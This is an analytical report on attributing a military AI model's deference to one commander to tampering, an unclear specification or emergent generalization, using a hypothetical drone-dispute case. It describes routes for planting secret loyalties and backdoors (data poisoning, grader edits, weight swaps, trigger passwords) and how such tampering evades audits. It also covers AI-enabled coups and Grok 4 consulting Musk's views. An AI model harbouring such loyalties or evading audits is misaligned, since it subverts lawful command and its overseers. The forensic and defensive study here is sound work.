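# Attributing Factional Behavior in a Military AI Model to Tampering, Ambiguous Specification or Emergent Generalization

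## The question, an example case and the terms it needs

Armed forces now use AI models to plan operations and support targeting, and these models have to respect a chain of command. *Factional behavior* is a model's systematic deference to a particular commander, unit or faction beyond what its rules justify. Attributing such behavior means finding out whether somebody put it there, whether the rules left open whom to obey, or whether it emerged from training that nobody corrupted.

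In a hypothetical case, commander A leads a task force and commander B leads the garrison that supports it. Both claim the same drone unit, and an AI model assigns the unit's flights. The model's written guidance is "follow the responsible commander", which works when only one of them has a claim. The logs contain 200 disputes that the guidance does not settle, because A is responsible for the mission and B for the base, so either could count as the responsible commander. The model follows A in 172 of them and B in 28.

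Chance does not explain this split. If the model had tossed a fair coin each time, A would have won about 100 disputes, with a standard deviation of about 7 (the square root of 200 × ½ × ½), and 172 is about ten standard deviations above that. But the tally does not yet show that the model prefers A. A's orders may have been more urgent on average, or may have arrived first, and a model with no preference between the two officers would then side with A just as often. Investigators have to rule out such explanations before they look for a cause.

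If the preference is real, it has three possible explanations. The first is *implantation*, in which someone deliberately tampers with the data, training code, graders or weights so that the model favours the orders or interests of a particular person or body, called the *principal*. In the hypothetical case, an engineer at the contractor might have slipped in training examples in which A always prevails.

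*Ambiguous specification* can cause factional behavior without anyone intending it. A *specification* is the set of written rules, examples and grading criteria that define whom the model should obey and how it should behave. The people who graded the model's answers may have taken "responsible commander" to mean whoever runs the operation and taught the model that interpretation.

*Emergent generalization* is behavior that nobody specified or planted, which the model learns from patterns in its training. Military writing often describes task-force commanders who give orders and garrisons that supply them. A model trained on that writing might apply the pattern to a dispute over drones.

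Ambiguity and generalization are easy to confuse, and asking what a clear rule would have changed helps to tell them apart. A sentence stating who controls the drones would have kept the graders from relying on their own interpretations. A habit learned from the wider training text could persist despite that sentence and reappear in situations its drafters did not foresee. The two causes also interact, because a vague rule leaves room for patterns the model has already learned.

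Real cases may mix the explanations. An officer on A's staff who notices that the rule is vague could volunteer to write the grading examples and resolve every doubtful one in A's favour. Each example would be defensible and no file would be forged, but the officer would have intended the result. Ambiguity that favours one person can also result from open pressure. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) describe a scenario in which a head of state argues that military robots should obey his orders because he is commander-in-chief. Developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state without specifying which takes priority when they conflict, so the robots sometimes carry out his illegal orders.

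### How a model acquires its behavior

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn a text into probabilities for what comes next. Programmers do not write its behavior line by line. *To regulate or not to regulate AI?* (Mafinyani, 2026) compares training to water carving a riverbed. The network starts as noise, and automatic adjustments over millions of scored attempts shape it.

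In *pretraining*, the first stage of training, the model processes an enormous body of text and, at each point, assigns a probability *p* to the word or piece of a word that actually comes next. Training adjusts the weights to reduce −log *p*, a penalty that grows as *p* shrinks. To predict well, the model has to learn patterns in the text, including which ranks command which and whose orders the people in it obey. The model could start to prefer officers like A at this stage, even if A's name never appears in the text.

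*Post-training* then shapes how the model behaves with users. Developers usually start by training the model to imitate demonstrations of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The specification takes effect at this stage. A sentence such as "follow the responsible commander" affects the model's weights only after someone turns it into examples, scores or training text, and whoever does so has to decide what it means.

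Graders may be people, ordinary programs or other AI models, and they make mistakes. Mafinyani notes that a grader who rewards answers that look true can teach a model to conceal its errors, and that training exercises that accidentally reward opposite behavior can teach it to be honest only when checked. Similarly, if some exercises reward obeying the mission commander and others reward obeying the base commander, the model may learn to rely on an incidental detail that predicts the score, such as a job title or a name.

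Reinforcement learning can also turn a slight preference among graders into a strong one in the model. Suppose graders prefer one of two answers six times in ten, and the model cannot tell in which cases they will. A model that imitates them gives that answer about 60 percent of the time. A model trained to maximize its score does best by giving it every time. If it gives the favoured answer with probability *q*, its expected score is 0.6*q* + 0.4(1 − *q*), or 0.4 + 0.2*q*, which is highest when *q* is 1. Developers normally add a penalty for moving too far from the earlier version of the model, which limits the drift without reversing it. So if the hypothetical model sides with A in 86 percent of disputes, that doesn't show that 86 percent of its examples or graders did.

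During training, developers save copies of the model's weights at intervals. Each copy is a *checkpoint*, and anyone who has it can run the model as it was at that point in training.

The last influences come at deployment, when the operator gives the model standing instructions and documents to consult, such as rosters, orders and earlier messages. These don't change the weights, but they can still determine the model's behavior. In the hypothetical case, a roster that lists A as "commander" and B as "support element" might account for much of the preference, and the same model with a different roster would then treat the two officers alike. A clerk could have written those labels as shorthand, or someone could have forged the roster.

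These stages rarely all take place in one organization. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026) lists defense contractors that have partnered with large AI developers and their backers: Anduril with OpenAI, Palantir with Microsoft, and Lockheed Martin with Meta. In such a partnership, the AI company may pretrain the model, the contractor may adapt it, and the command may supply the documents. Each would then have an opportunity to tamper, and each would hold only some of the records of what happened.

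An inspector also cannot judge a model just by looking at the finished product. Help Net Security recounts that inspectors under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty used neutron signatures to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one with the same first stage. A model's weights and code have no comparable signature to show whether it will follow an order it should refuse. Investigators have to run the model, study its internal workings or reconstruct how it was made.

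### Where a preference came from, and what it is a preference for

The essay *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* separates two questions that people tend to confuse. "Schemers" are models that hide their aims from the people who oversee them. The first question, about origin, is whether an attacker inserted the motivation or it emerged by accident from training. The second, about content, is whether the motivation is loyalty to a particular principal or something else. There are four combinations of answers, each with an example adapted from the essay.

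| Origin | Loyalty to a principal | Some other motivation |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional | A laboratory employee tampers with post-training data to make the model loyal to that employee | An extremist poisons pretraining data to insert an ideology |
| Accidental | A badly designed reward leads the model to settle into loyalty to the chief executive | The model develops a drive for self-preservation during reinforcement learning |

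The essay puts most of the probability on two of these cells, intentional loyalties and accidental motives of other kinds. This is a judgement rather than a count of cases. It is reasonable because an attacker has an obvious reason to choose loyalty, while no one chooses a motive that arises by accident. But the content of a motive alone doesn't show whether someone intended it, because loyalty can also arise by accident, for example if serving one person's interests happens to be a good way to earn reward in training. In the hypothetical case, implantation belongs in the top row, and an unclear rule and an unplanned generalization belong in the bottom row. All three can produce the same 172 decisions for A.

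The term *secret loyalty* is not used consistently in this field. In *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, Kwon and colleagues (2026) use it for a model that advances a specific actor's interests without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. Their summary, *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, adds that somebody must have caused this intentionally, while the essay on schemers also covers accidental secret loyalties. The stricter usage is better for an investigation, and under it nobody can call the hypothetical model secretly loyal to A until they have evidence that someone intended this. "Factional behavior" describes what the logs may show without assuming a cause.

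The content of a loyalty also needs careful definition, because loyalty takes several forms. A model may work out what its principal wants and promote it unasked. It may perform better, or ignore restrictions, when it believes a task comes from the principal. Or it may only think too highly of the principal and give that person's statements too much credence. The essay on schemers counts all of these as ways a secret loyalty might appear, and a reader of the hypothetical log could not tell them apart. A model that overrates A's situation reports would give A the drones in most disputes, even if it had no disposition to help A in other matters.

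Grok 4, a deployed civilian model from Elon Musk's company xAI, shows how hard it is to determine the cause of a model's behavior from outside, even when the behavior itself is easy to see. In July 2025, users found that it consulted Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. According to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, xAI acknowledged the behavior as unintended and traced it to the model's knowledge of where it came from. The essay on schemers suggests that Musk's interests may have served as a proxy for reward in training. The research agenda leaves open whether anyone intended the behavior.

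### What depends on the answer

The remedy depends on the cause. If someone implanted the preference, the command has to find that person, revoke their access and discard or repair whatever they touched. If the rule was unclear, the command has to rewrite it and train the model on the new version. If the preference emerged from ordinary training, the data or the scoring has to change. Any wrong diagnosis does harm. Adding a sentence about drones to the rule may not remove a preference that someone implanted to survive such a change. If the preference came from the graders' habits, dismissing an innocent officer on A's staff leaves those habits in place, and the next model will probably favour A too.

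The accusation is serious for the officer, and finding a loyalty in a model supports it less than it seems to. The essay on schemers argues that a model's attachment to a laboratory employee might be an odd quirk of language models, which would justify a closer look at the model but not at the employee. The more prominent the person is in the training data, the weaker the attachment is as evidence against anyone. Signs that somebody designed it to escape notice would be much stronger evidence. If A is a celebrated general, a model might defer to A largely because its training data mentions A often.

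The answer also determines which other models need checking. If an insider tampered with the model, they may have altered every other system they could access, so all of those need checking. If the cause was a vague rule or a skewed set of examples, the models to check are those that reused the same documents or data. Davidson and colleagues worry about a further route, in which AI systems that help build their successors pass a loyalty from one generation to the next until it reaches military systems. They were writing in April 2025 about AI far more capable than any that then existed, and thought it would be very difficult at that time to insert a secret loyalty into a prominent system undetected.

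The most serious possibility is that somebody is preparing a coup. Even a single drone unit could matter, since Davidson and colleagues point out that coups have succeeded with very few soldiers when other forces did not intervene. In 1967, sixty troops deposed the president of Dahomey. Still, winning disputes over flights is far from commanding a model that will join an attack on the government, and 172 decisions for A are not evidence of a plot.

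A factional preference that nobody planted could still be dangerous. Davidson and colleagues think militaries are less likely to deploy AI trained to take part in coups than AI that was never trained on the subject and might generalize from obeying ordinary orders to obeying orders that form part of a coup. Anyone who could reliably find out which systems would go along with a coup would run much less risk in attempting one. If Commander A learned of an accidental preference, the commander could report it or keep quiet and use it. The essay on schemers describes accidental loyalties as less worrying than planted ones because they don't come with a principal who is already seeking power. But its author guesses that at least two heads of AI laboratories would side with a model that turned out to be loyal to them.

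### Whether a real military case exists

Three searches of English-language news, up to early October 2026, found no report of a military model with a hidden loyalty to a commander or faction. This is weak evidence that none exists, because the searches covered only news, and a force that found such a loyalty in a system on a classified network would have good reason not to disclose it.

The military uses these models widely enough for the question to matter. The Pentagon opened its GenAI.mil portal in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini and announced in January 2026 that it would add Grok, according to *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth jabs Anthropic over safety policies* (Albergotti, 2026). In the strategy it published at the time, the Pentagon wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government, both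 cleared for controlled but unclassified information, followed at the end of August 2026, according to *The Pentagon's AI Rush Is Creating a Security Weakness* (Cody, 2026). The searches found no evidence that the military versions of Grok share the civilian model's tendency to consult Musk's views.

The closest public dispute over who controls a military model concerned limits that a supplier had set in writing, where the Pentagon could read and contest them. In March 2026 a senior Pentagon official, Emil Michael, complained that under some AI contracts a model could in theory stop in the middle of an operation if an operator broke the terms of service, as iTnews reports in *AI contract restrictions could threaten military missions, US official says*. The available evidence on undisclosed loyalties comes from civilian systems such as Grok 4 and from *model organisms*, which are models that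 researchers deliberately give a known flaw to test whether their methods find it.

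## How a loyalty is deliberately implanted and what traces it leaves

Someone implanting a loyalty has to change the model's training data, the scores it receives in training, its specification, its weights or the instructions it gets in use. Each change requires different access and leaves different traces, so investigators can start by working out who could have made each one.

### Where someone can intervene

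Pretraining data is the easiest target for an outsider to reach, because developers collect much of it from the public web. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) describe how a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories. DeepSeek trained its R1 model on that text, and users could then bypass the model's safety guardrails. An outsider can't control whether planted text survives the developer's filters or has the intended effect, and Banerjee and Aarne think it unclear whether this route could produce a sophisticated loyalty. The trace is the planted document, along with its web address and collection date if the developer kept them. Access logs will contain nothing unusual, because the developer's own software fetched the page.

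Post-training data is mostly private, so tampering with it usually takes an insider, such as the contractor's engineer in the hypothetical case. An insider can study the filters and write examples that pass them. Banerjee and Aarne also think developers probably vet this data less carefully than web text. An insider's tampering leaves a batch of examples with an author and an upload time, plus a list of the files used in the training run. Outsiders can tamper in one way, by rating answers, because some developers train on user ratings. Officers on A's staff could shift the hypothetical model by approving every answer that favours A, which would leave a log of ratings by account.

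Someone who controls the grader can implant a loyalty to A without writing any examples, by rewording an AI grader's instructions, altering a scoring program or choosing graders who already side with A. The model produces the answers favouring A itself, and training reinforces them, so a search of the dataset for planted text finds nothing. The evidence is in the version history of the scoring code and in the scores. If the developer kept the model's old answers, investigators can rescore them with the versions of the grader from before and after a suspicious change and compare the results.

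An edit to the specification is the easiest kind of tampering to read because it leaves a commit, a saved change to a file that records its author, its time and the text it replaced. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* lists "chain-of-command hijacking" among the attacks that researchers should test. For an AI model, the chain of command is the order of priority among those whose instructions it follows. A military model is already trained to obey one, so an attacker may not need to teach it a new aim. Changing "responsible commander" to "mission commander" would favour A in the hypothetical case, but an honest drafter might make the same edit for good reasons, so the commit would identify the drafter without establishing the motive.

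Anyone with write access to the stored weights can alter them directly. Banerjee and Aarne consider crude alterations easy to spot, because zeroed weights are visible and random noise raises the model's prediction errors well above the values the developer logged for each checkpoint. But such changes damage a model rather than make it loyal. A more serious danger is that someone replaces the real model with a disloyal version trained elsewhere. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a research note from an organization that studies the effects of advanced AI, calls this probably the easiest route wherever a company doesn't reliably prevent it. The author suspected in January 2026 that leading AI companies did not reliably prevent it.

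A swap is also easy to detect if the developer signed a checksum for each checkpoint. A checksum is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if any part of the file does, so a replaced file won't match. Without signed checksums, investigators can compare the deployed weights with the last checkpoint they trust and check whether the logged training accounts for the difference.

The last opportunity to implant a loyalty comes at deployment, when the command's own staff may control the standing instructions and the rosters. Tampering at this stage leaves traces in the history of those files and in logs of the text the model received. This is the easiest cause to test, because investigators can remove the suspect text and run the model again. Deployment logs can also expose much earlier tampering, because if a password triggers the loyalty, someone has to supply it while the model is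 in use. Forethought describes an insider who places the password in a code base or in the standing instructions, where a search could find it even after the training records are gone.

### How little data a backdoor needs

The trace in the training data can be very small. A *backdoor* is a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested how many poisoned documents it takes to create one (Souly, Rando et al., 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights), and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's data. Every poisoned document began with ordinary text, continued with a trigger phrase and ended in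 gibberish, so that the model would learn to produce gibberish after the trigger.

The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on models of every size, although the largest trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text. The researchers measured success by perplexity, a score that rises as text becomes less predictable. A rise of 50 already meant visibly broken text, and the successful attacks produced rises of more than 200 by the end of training.

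Investigators therefore can't dismiss a suspicious batch just because it is a tiny share of the data, and they can't expect to find one by reading at random. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the largest model trained on 260 billion. If ordinary documents were about as long, the dataset held about 155 million documents, and one in 620,000 was poisoned. A team that read 10,000 documents at random would have a 1.6 percent chance of seeing at least one poisoned document, and it would have to read about 430,000 to have a 50 percent chance. Investigators need a lead, such as a commander's name, a source or a date. If they know the trigger, a text search will find every document that contains it.

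Random sampling is much more likely to catch poisoned examples in post-training, where datasets are smaller. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples, rather than their share, also mattered most in fine-tuning. If 250 examples out of 20,000 are poisoned, a random sample of 200 has about a 92 percent chance of including at least one, although whoever reads the sample still has to recognize it. They also found that continued training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples. A faint preference in the deployed model may therefore have been stronger in an earlier checkpoint.

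The study does not show that 250 documents could make a model loyal to someone. According to Anthropic's account, it is unclear whether the result holds for larger models or for more complex behaviors, which earlier work found harder to implant. Producing gibberish after a phrase requires a single association, whereas Kwon argues in *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* that a loyal model has to learn who its principal is, what that person wants and when acting would help. He expects this to take more data, which would give investigators more to find, but he calls the amount uncertain. Banerjee and Aarne think the difference lies mainly in the model's abilities, so the same poisoning that gives one model a simple bias might give a more capable one a loyalty that it pursues strategically. If so, investigators could infer little from the number of planted documents about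 how far the resulting loyalty extends.

Siding with A over drones is closer to a simple association than to a strategy, so a small batch might be enough to implant it in the hypothetical case. The gibberish experiment cannot show whether it would be.

### How broad the loyalty is

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, by Kwon and colleagues, is the most systematic account of these loyalties. It distinguishes secret loyalties, which are intended but undisclosed, from overt ones, such as a directive in a published specification, which public scrutiny can address. If the hypothetical model's published guidance included "when in doubt, follow A", the model would be openly partial to A.

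They classify secret loyalties along two dimensions. Breadth of activation ranges from loyalties that activate only on a narrow trigger chosen by the attacker to those where the model assesses each situation to decide whether to act. Breadth of action ranges from one fixed act to anything the model assesses as serving the principal. The table shows what investigators would probably see at each extreme.

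| Activation | Action | What investigators would probably see |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow trigger | Fixed | Normal behavior in almost every test, then the same act whenever the trigger appears |
| Narrow trigger | Chosen by the model | Normal behavior until the trigger appears, then varied help for the principal, some of it unlike any training example |
| Broad | Fixed | The same favour in many ordinary situations, visible in a tally of decisions |
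| Broad | Chosen by the model | Favours that vary with the stakes and the risk of discovery, with no single act that recurs |

Searching for a trigger makes sense in the first two cases. When the loyalty is broadly active, there may be no trigger to find, and investigators have to compare how the model treats different people. A model that decides for itself when to act may also leave evidence when it does nothing. Kwon suggests looking for signs that it considered helping its principal and decided against it, for example because the risk was too high.

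The hypothetical log fits the third row best, since A wins 172 of 200 ordinary disputes and no password seems to be involved. But the log covers only one kind of decision, so it can't rule out the fourth row. The 28 decisions for B may not settle the question. A model that chose when to favor A would tend to give B the flights that mattered least to A, but so would a model with a mild bias that also considered how badly each officer needed the drones.

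A preference that shows up so often is poorly hidden. A careful attacker might have made it appear only when a trigger was present, but someone who wanted more drones for A would need it to work in everyday disputes.

### Whether tampering has to leave evidence

*How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* argues that investigators can expect to find evidence of implantation because an attacker has to act on the training process from outside. Defenders control the points where people can add data, change feedback, edit weights or issue instructions, and tampering there leaves traces in logs, data, commit histories or weight differences. A motive that arises from the training process itself leaves no such traces because nobody tampered with it. The essay cites an experiment in which auditors identified a model's hidden objective after they found the training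 data that had implanted it.

The argument is stronger against a habit that the model picked up by itself than against ambiguous specification. In the hypothetical case, whoever wrote "follow the responsible commander" and the graders who interpreted it also acted through the interface, so their work is in the same histories where an attacker's would be. A record of a human act therefore doesn't distinguish tampering from an honest mistake. Investigators need further evidence, such as unauthorized access, a change its author can't explain or an attempt to hide a change.

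Insiders may leave none of these traces. An engineer whose job is to edit training data makes the same kind of commit when planting examples as when doing routine work. Senior executives are harder still to catch because, as Banerjee and Aarne point out, they can often override security controls, present unusual access as a business need and influence the internal review. The two authors also know of no court that has tested whether the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers employees who subvert a model through legitimate access. The interface argument holds only if the defenders and the attacker are different people. If the person who approves changes also made the suspicious one, investigators need records that this person could not alter and reviewers who don't report to them.

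An AI agent, rather than a person, may have made a change. Banerjee and Aarne count misaligned AI agents, meaning systems with aims their developers did not intend, among the possible attackers, since developers use AI to help build new models. If an agent's account added the batch that favours A, investigators also need the instructions that people gave the agent. If those include an order to favour A, investigators could trace the change to whoever wrote the order.

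Data that looks innocuous is a different problem, because the record of its arrival survives but reading it doesn't reveal the tampering. Banerjee and Aarne cite experiments in which poisoned examples got past an AI judge that had been given the exact details of the attack. Less disguised data is easier to catch. Lamerton and Roger's *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports that monitoring the dataset reliably identified the poisoned samples behind the loyalties they built. Kwon's essay adds that disguised data has so far transmitted a fondness for a country, which falls far short of a strategy for advancing its interests. But even a mild fondness for A might be enough to change the outcome of a dispute over drones. If investigators read a batch and find nothing suspicious, they still have to ask who produced it, with what model and why it entered the training set.

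The essay on schemers notes that an attacker who knows the audits can use computers outside the developer's control to keep refining an attack until the model passes. The developer's records might then contain only the finished batch or the replaced file.

A lack of traces is therefore evidence against implantation only if the records would have shown an implantation. Forethought recommends that companies keep tamper-proof records of all training data, so that an attacker can't add data without leaving a record. In the hypothetical case, a complete and clean record from the contractor would be evidence against tampering there, but it wouldn't show what the AI company did during pretraining or who edited the command's roster.

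### Features that suggest design

The behavior itself can also suggest that somebody designed it, especially if there are signs of concealment. It would be more suspicious if the hypothetical model treated A and B alike in official tests but favoured A in operations, or if the batch of training data behind the preference carried a false label. The first pattern might arise innocently if training that penalizes visible favoritism taught the model to avoid it only when it recognizes a test. A false label is harder to explain innocently. The essay on schemers describes an imagined employee who claims to have built a disloyal model for research and says its transcripts leaked into the training data. The author doubts that such a story would survive scrutiny, and investigators could check whether the project existed and when.

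Precise targeting also suggests tampering. The backdoors that Souly and colleagues built responded to the exact trigger and mostly ignored similar phrases. A loyalty implanted by name might likewise make the model favour A over B without favouring other task-force commanders over their garrisons. If the hypothetical model sides with every task-force commander, the graders' interpretation or a pattern from military writing is a simpler explanation. Tampering would still be possible, because training may produce a different goal from the one an attacker intended, and a general preference for task-force commanders could be a failed attempt to make the model favour A.

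An obscure beneficiary narrows the search for a loyalty's source. If A is a little-known officer whose name hardly appears in public text, pretraining is unlikely to have taught the model to prefer A by name. The name probably came from post-training data or deployment documents, which have far fewer authors. One of those authors might have used A's name in every sample exercise simply because it was convenient.

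The last feature is a way for the model to recognize its principal. The essay on schemers argues that a model which takes instructions from a principal must be able to distinguish that person from everyone else, by a password, private knowledge or writing style. This makes the tampering easier to detect, because investigators can impersonate the principal and see whether the model's behavior changes. In the hypothetical case, ordinary orders carry A's name, so a response to the name proves little. A response to an odd phrase that no manual requires and that appears only in A's messages would be much harder to explain as an accident. But if the model only has to give A the drones, it can identify A from the roster, so the lack of a secret signal would not be evidence against tampering.

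## How an unclear definition of lawful authority favors one commander

A rule that doesn't specify whom to obey can make a model favor one commander even if nobody has tampered with it. In the hypothetical case, the rule "follow the responsible commander" could have been clearer, but military authority is hard to define in a sentence because so much of it depends on orders that change.

### What the law settles and what it leaves to orders

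Section 162 of Title 10, the part of federal law on the armed forces, sets the US chain of command from the president to the secretary of defense and then to the combatant commander, who leads forces from several services. PolicyRisk's *Title 10, §162*, an annotated copy of the statute, notes that this chain applies "unless the President directs otherwise". Section 164, reproduced in OpenJurist's *10 USC 164*, lets combatant commanders direct operations, training and logistics and prescribe the chain of command among their own forces, though the president or the secretary can override this authority.

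Nobody can write the chain of command into a model permanently. The statutes establish who may decide, but who controls a particular drone unit depends on the latest valid order. A model that lacks that order can't determine who controls the unit from the law alone. In the hypothetical case, an officer senior to both A and B could end the disputes with a one-line order assigning the drones.

A unit can also have two superiors at once. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, servicemembers belong permanently to a military department such as the Army, which trains and equips them. The department then provides them to a combatant command, which conducts operations. Military doctrine similarly distinguishes operational control, the authority to assign tasks and direct forces on a mission, from administrative control, which covers support such as personnel, supply and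 maintenance. If A wants a drone over a convoy at noon and B wants it grounded for an overdue inspection, A can cite operational control and B can cite administrative control.

National Guard troops normally answer to their state's governor but come under the president when called into federal service. Federal law allows one officer to command both kinds of troops at the same time if the president authorizes it and the governor consents. This *dual-status commander* takes the president's orders for the federal troops and the governor's for the state troops, through separate chains of command. If the governor wants drones to search for flood survivors and the president wants them elsewhere, the instruction "obey the commander" doesn't determine which order the model should follow, because the same officer receives both. The model would need information about whether the drones belong to the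 state or the federal force.

Sometimes the dispute is over who holds the highest office. Under the Twenty-fifth Amendment, the vice president and a majority of the cabinet can declare the president unable to serve. If the president then declares that the inability has ended, the vice president and a cabinet majority have four days to contest it. Most scholars think the vice president stays in charge during those four days, but the wording can also be read to mean that the president resumes power at once. If the two gave opposite orders in that period, a model told to obey the president would have to choose one of these readings to decide whose orders to follow.

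### From a vague sentence to a settled habit

Suppose the contractor in the hypothetical case writes short descriptions of two officers claiming the same aircraft. Labellers, the people who mark the right answers, must choose which claim should win under "follow the responsible commander". Officers from A's headquarters plan missions, so they tend to pick whoever runs the mission. Officers from B's garrison would more often pick whoever answers for the aircraft and the base. The contractor recruits mostly from A's headquarters because it requested the system and has staff to spare. The labels can therefore favor A even if nobody involved wants to help A.

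Taking a majority vote among labellers corrects random errors but amplifies a preference that most of them share. Suppose that 70 percent of a large pool of labellers come from A's headquarters and always choose the mission commander, while the rest always choose the base commander. With one labeller per example, 70 percent of the labels favour the mission commander. If the contractor tries to improve quality by taking the majority view of three labellers, the share rises to 78 percent (0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3). With five labellers, it rises to 84 percent.

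Reinforcement learning can then turn the labels into a habit. With one labeller per example, siding with the mission commander earns an average score of 0.7 and siding with the base commander earns 0.3, a difference of 0.4. If training maximizes the score minus a standard penalty for drifting from the earlier model, the model's odds of siding with the mission commander end up at

odds after training = odds before training × e^(*d*/*β*)

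where *d* is the difference in average score and *β* is the strength of the penalty. The hypothetical log, with 172 decisions for A and 28 for B, gives odds of about 6.1 to 1. A model that started at even odds would reach them with a *d* of 0.4 and a *β* of 0.22. With the same penalty, unanimous labellers would push it to about 99 percent, and evenly divided ones wouldn't move it at all.

Honest labels split 70 to 30 could therefore account for the whole tilt. The tally can't show that they did, because a different penalty or starting point could produce the same odds. Investigators need the labels, the penalty setting and the checkpoint from before this stage of training. They also need to know how much real officers' interpretations depend on where those officers serve, which investigators could measure by giving the same examples to officers from other posts.

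An AI grader also has to choose an interpretation, and it may be more one-sided than a mixed group of officers. When officers disagree, the minority answer still earns some reward. A single AI grader that leans slightly towards the mission commander may choose that interpretation almost every time, which brings *d* close to 1. The contractor might not notice this choice, because no person wrote it down. If the grader gave explanations for its scores and the contractor kept them, investigators can check them for the interpretation.

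The model could then apply its habit of favoring one commander to disputes over fuel or repair slots that no labeller saw. When only one officer has a claim, the labellers agree, and the model learns no preference from their labels. If the bias comes from unclear guidance, it should therefore be strongest in disputes that the guidance leaves open.

### Whom published specifications tell a model to obey

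The large AI developers have published their own rules on whom a model should obey. OpenAI's rules are in its Model Spec, last updated on 29 October 2026. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores como un humano* (2026) describes a system in which OpenAI sets the limits, developers direct their applications within them, and users steer the model's work within both. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found this chain of command fundamentally unchanged from the previous version. Only the Spec can contain root-level instructions, which outrank all others. Users can explicitly override user-level principles, and context alone can override the weakest defaults.

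This hierarchy ranks people by their role in a deployment, not by military rank. If the contractor is the developer and A and B are both users, neither A nor B has priority over the other. The contractor could set a priority in its own instructions, but "follow the responsible commander" doesn't set one. According to Mowshowitz, under the new version the model should cover every plausible meaning of an ambiguous request if it can, and seek clarification as needed. One drone can't fly both missions, so the model would have to ask. If it asks only the officer who sent the request, that officer gets to settle the dispute.

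Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The contractor could make the same mistake by training the hypothetical model on a thousand examples in which only one officer has a claim. Those examples would teach it nothing about the 200 disputes.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, also ranks the company, the businesses that deploy Claude and the users, but it deals at more length with illegitimate power. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the *California Law Review*, quotes a passage that compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters. Claude should likewise refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether someone is gaining power by a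 fair process or by fraud, coercion or evasion of legal limits. It should also consider whether that person acts openly and can be held to account by courts, elections or a free press.

These tests would count heavily against a general who sent drones to disperse a parliament. They don't distinguish between A and B, who both hold their posts lawfully, answer to the same superiors and make their claims openly. The constitution allows for several users with authority over different matters, such as one in charge of a project's design and another of its resources. But it leaves it to the business deploying Claude to specify who has authority over what, and in the hypothetical case nobody has specified this.

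Legal scholar Yuval Shany observes that many parts of Claude's constitution offer broad principles rather than clear-cut rules, though it also gives definitions, examples and a ranking of priorities (University of Oxford, *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*). Broad principles can cover situations that no drafter foresaw, but they leave more for graders to decide. Anthropic wrote the constitution for its general-access models and acknowledges that some specialized models don't fully fit it, so investigators can't assume that a military version of Claude followed it.

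Published specifications also change. OpenAI's previous version dated from 18 August 2026, ten weeks before the current one. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Mowshowitz expects that Anthropic's will need amending as circumstances change. Investigators should therefore read the version the graders used, which may not be the latest.

### How models split when a specification is unclear

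Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, measured how often models diverge when legitimate principles conflict. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude had expressed in real conversations, and had three AI models write requests in which the two values conflicted. In one, a user wanted a paragraph promising the board, without caveats, that a move to the cloud would halve IT costs, so the model had to choose between following the instruction and giving sound business advice. The researchers also generated versions in which the user already leaned towards one value, which made a neutral answer harder. They produced more than 410,000 scenarios and selected about 300,000 that differed enough from one another.

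Twelve models answered the scenarios: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, and one each from Google and xAI. For each scenario, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale from 0 (strongly opposes a value) to 6 (strongly favours it) and scored every answer for both values. Zhang and colleagues measured disagreement as the standard deviation of the models' scores on whichever value divided them more. A standard deviation of 1.5 means at least two models were three or more points apart, the distance between neutral and strongly in favour. In more than 220,000 scenarios, at least one pair of models disagreed significantly, and in more than 70,000, most of the models diverged.

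Models from different companies may disagree only because the companies want different things. Comparing OpenAI's five models is more informative, because OpenAI trains them all to follow the same published document. Three AI judges checked the models' answers against that document and found that all five failed in 1.1 percent of randomly chosen scenarios, but in 5.1 percent of scenarios where the models disagreed strongly. If the models give several different kinds of answer and the judges reject all of them, the rules may contradict each other. Zhang and colleagues found such contradictions, for instance between the rule to assume that users mean well and the rule to withhold information that might be dangerous.

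In other scenarios, the answers differed widely but all passed, because the document lacked the detail to show which was best. The hypothetical case is similar, since a judge whose only guidance was "follow the responsible commander" would have to pass a decision for either A or B.

The judges also disagreed with one another. Of 5,000 answers, Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1 percent as non-compliant or ambiguous, Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 36.5 percent and o3 flagged 35.5 percent. Any two of them agreed about 72 percent of the time on average, compared with about 52 percent expected by chance. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of these disagreements to different interpretations of the document rather than to oversights. A contractor that chooses one of these models as a grader is therefore also choosing an interpretation of the document.

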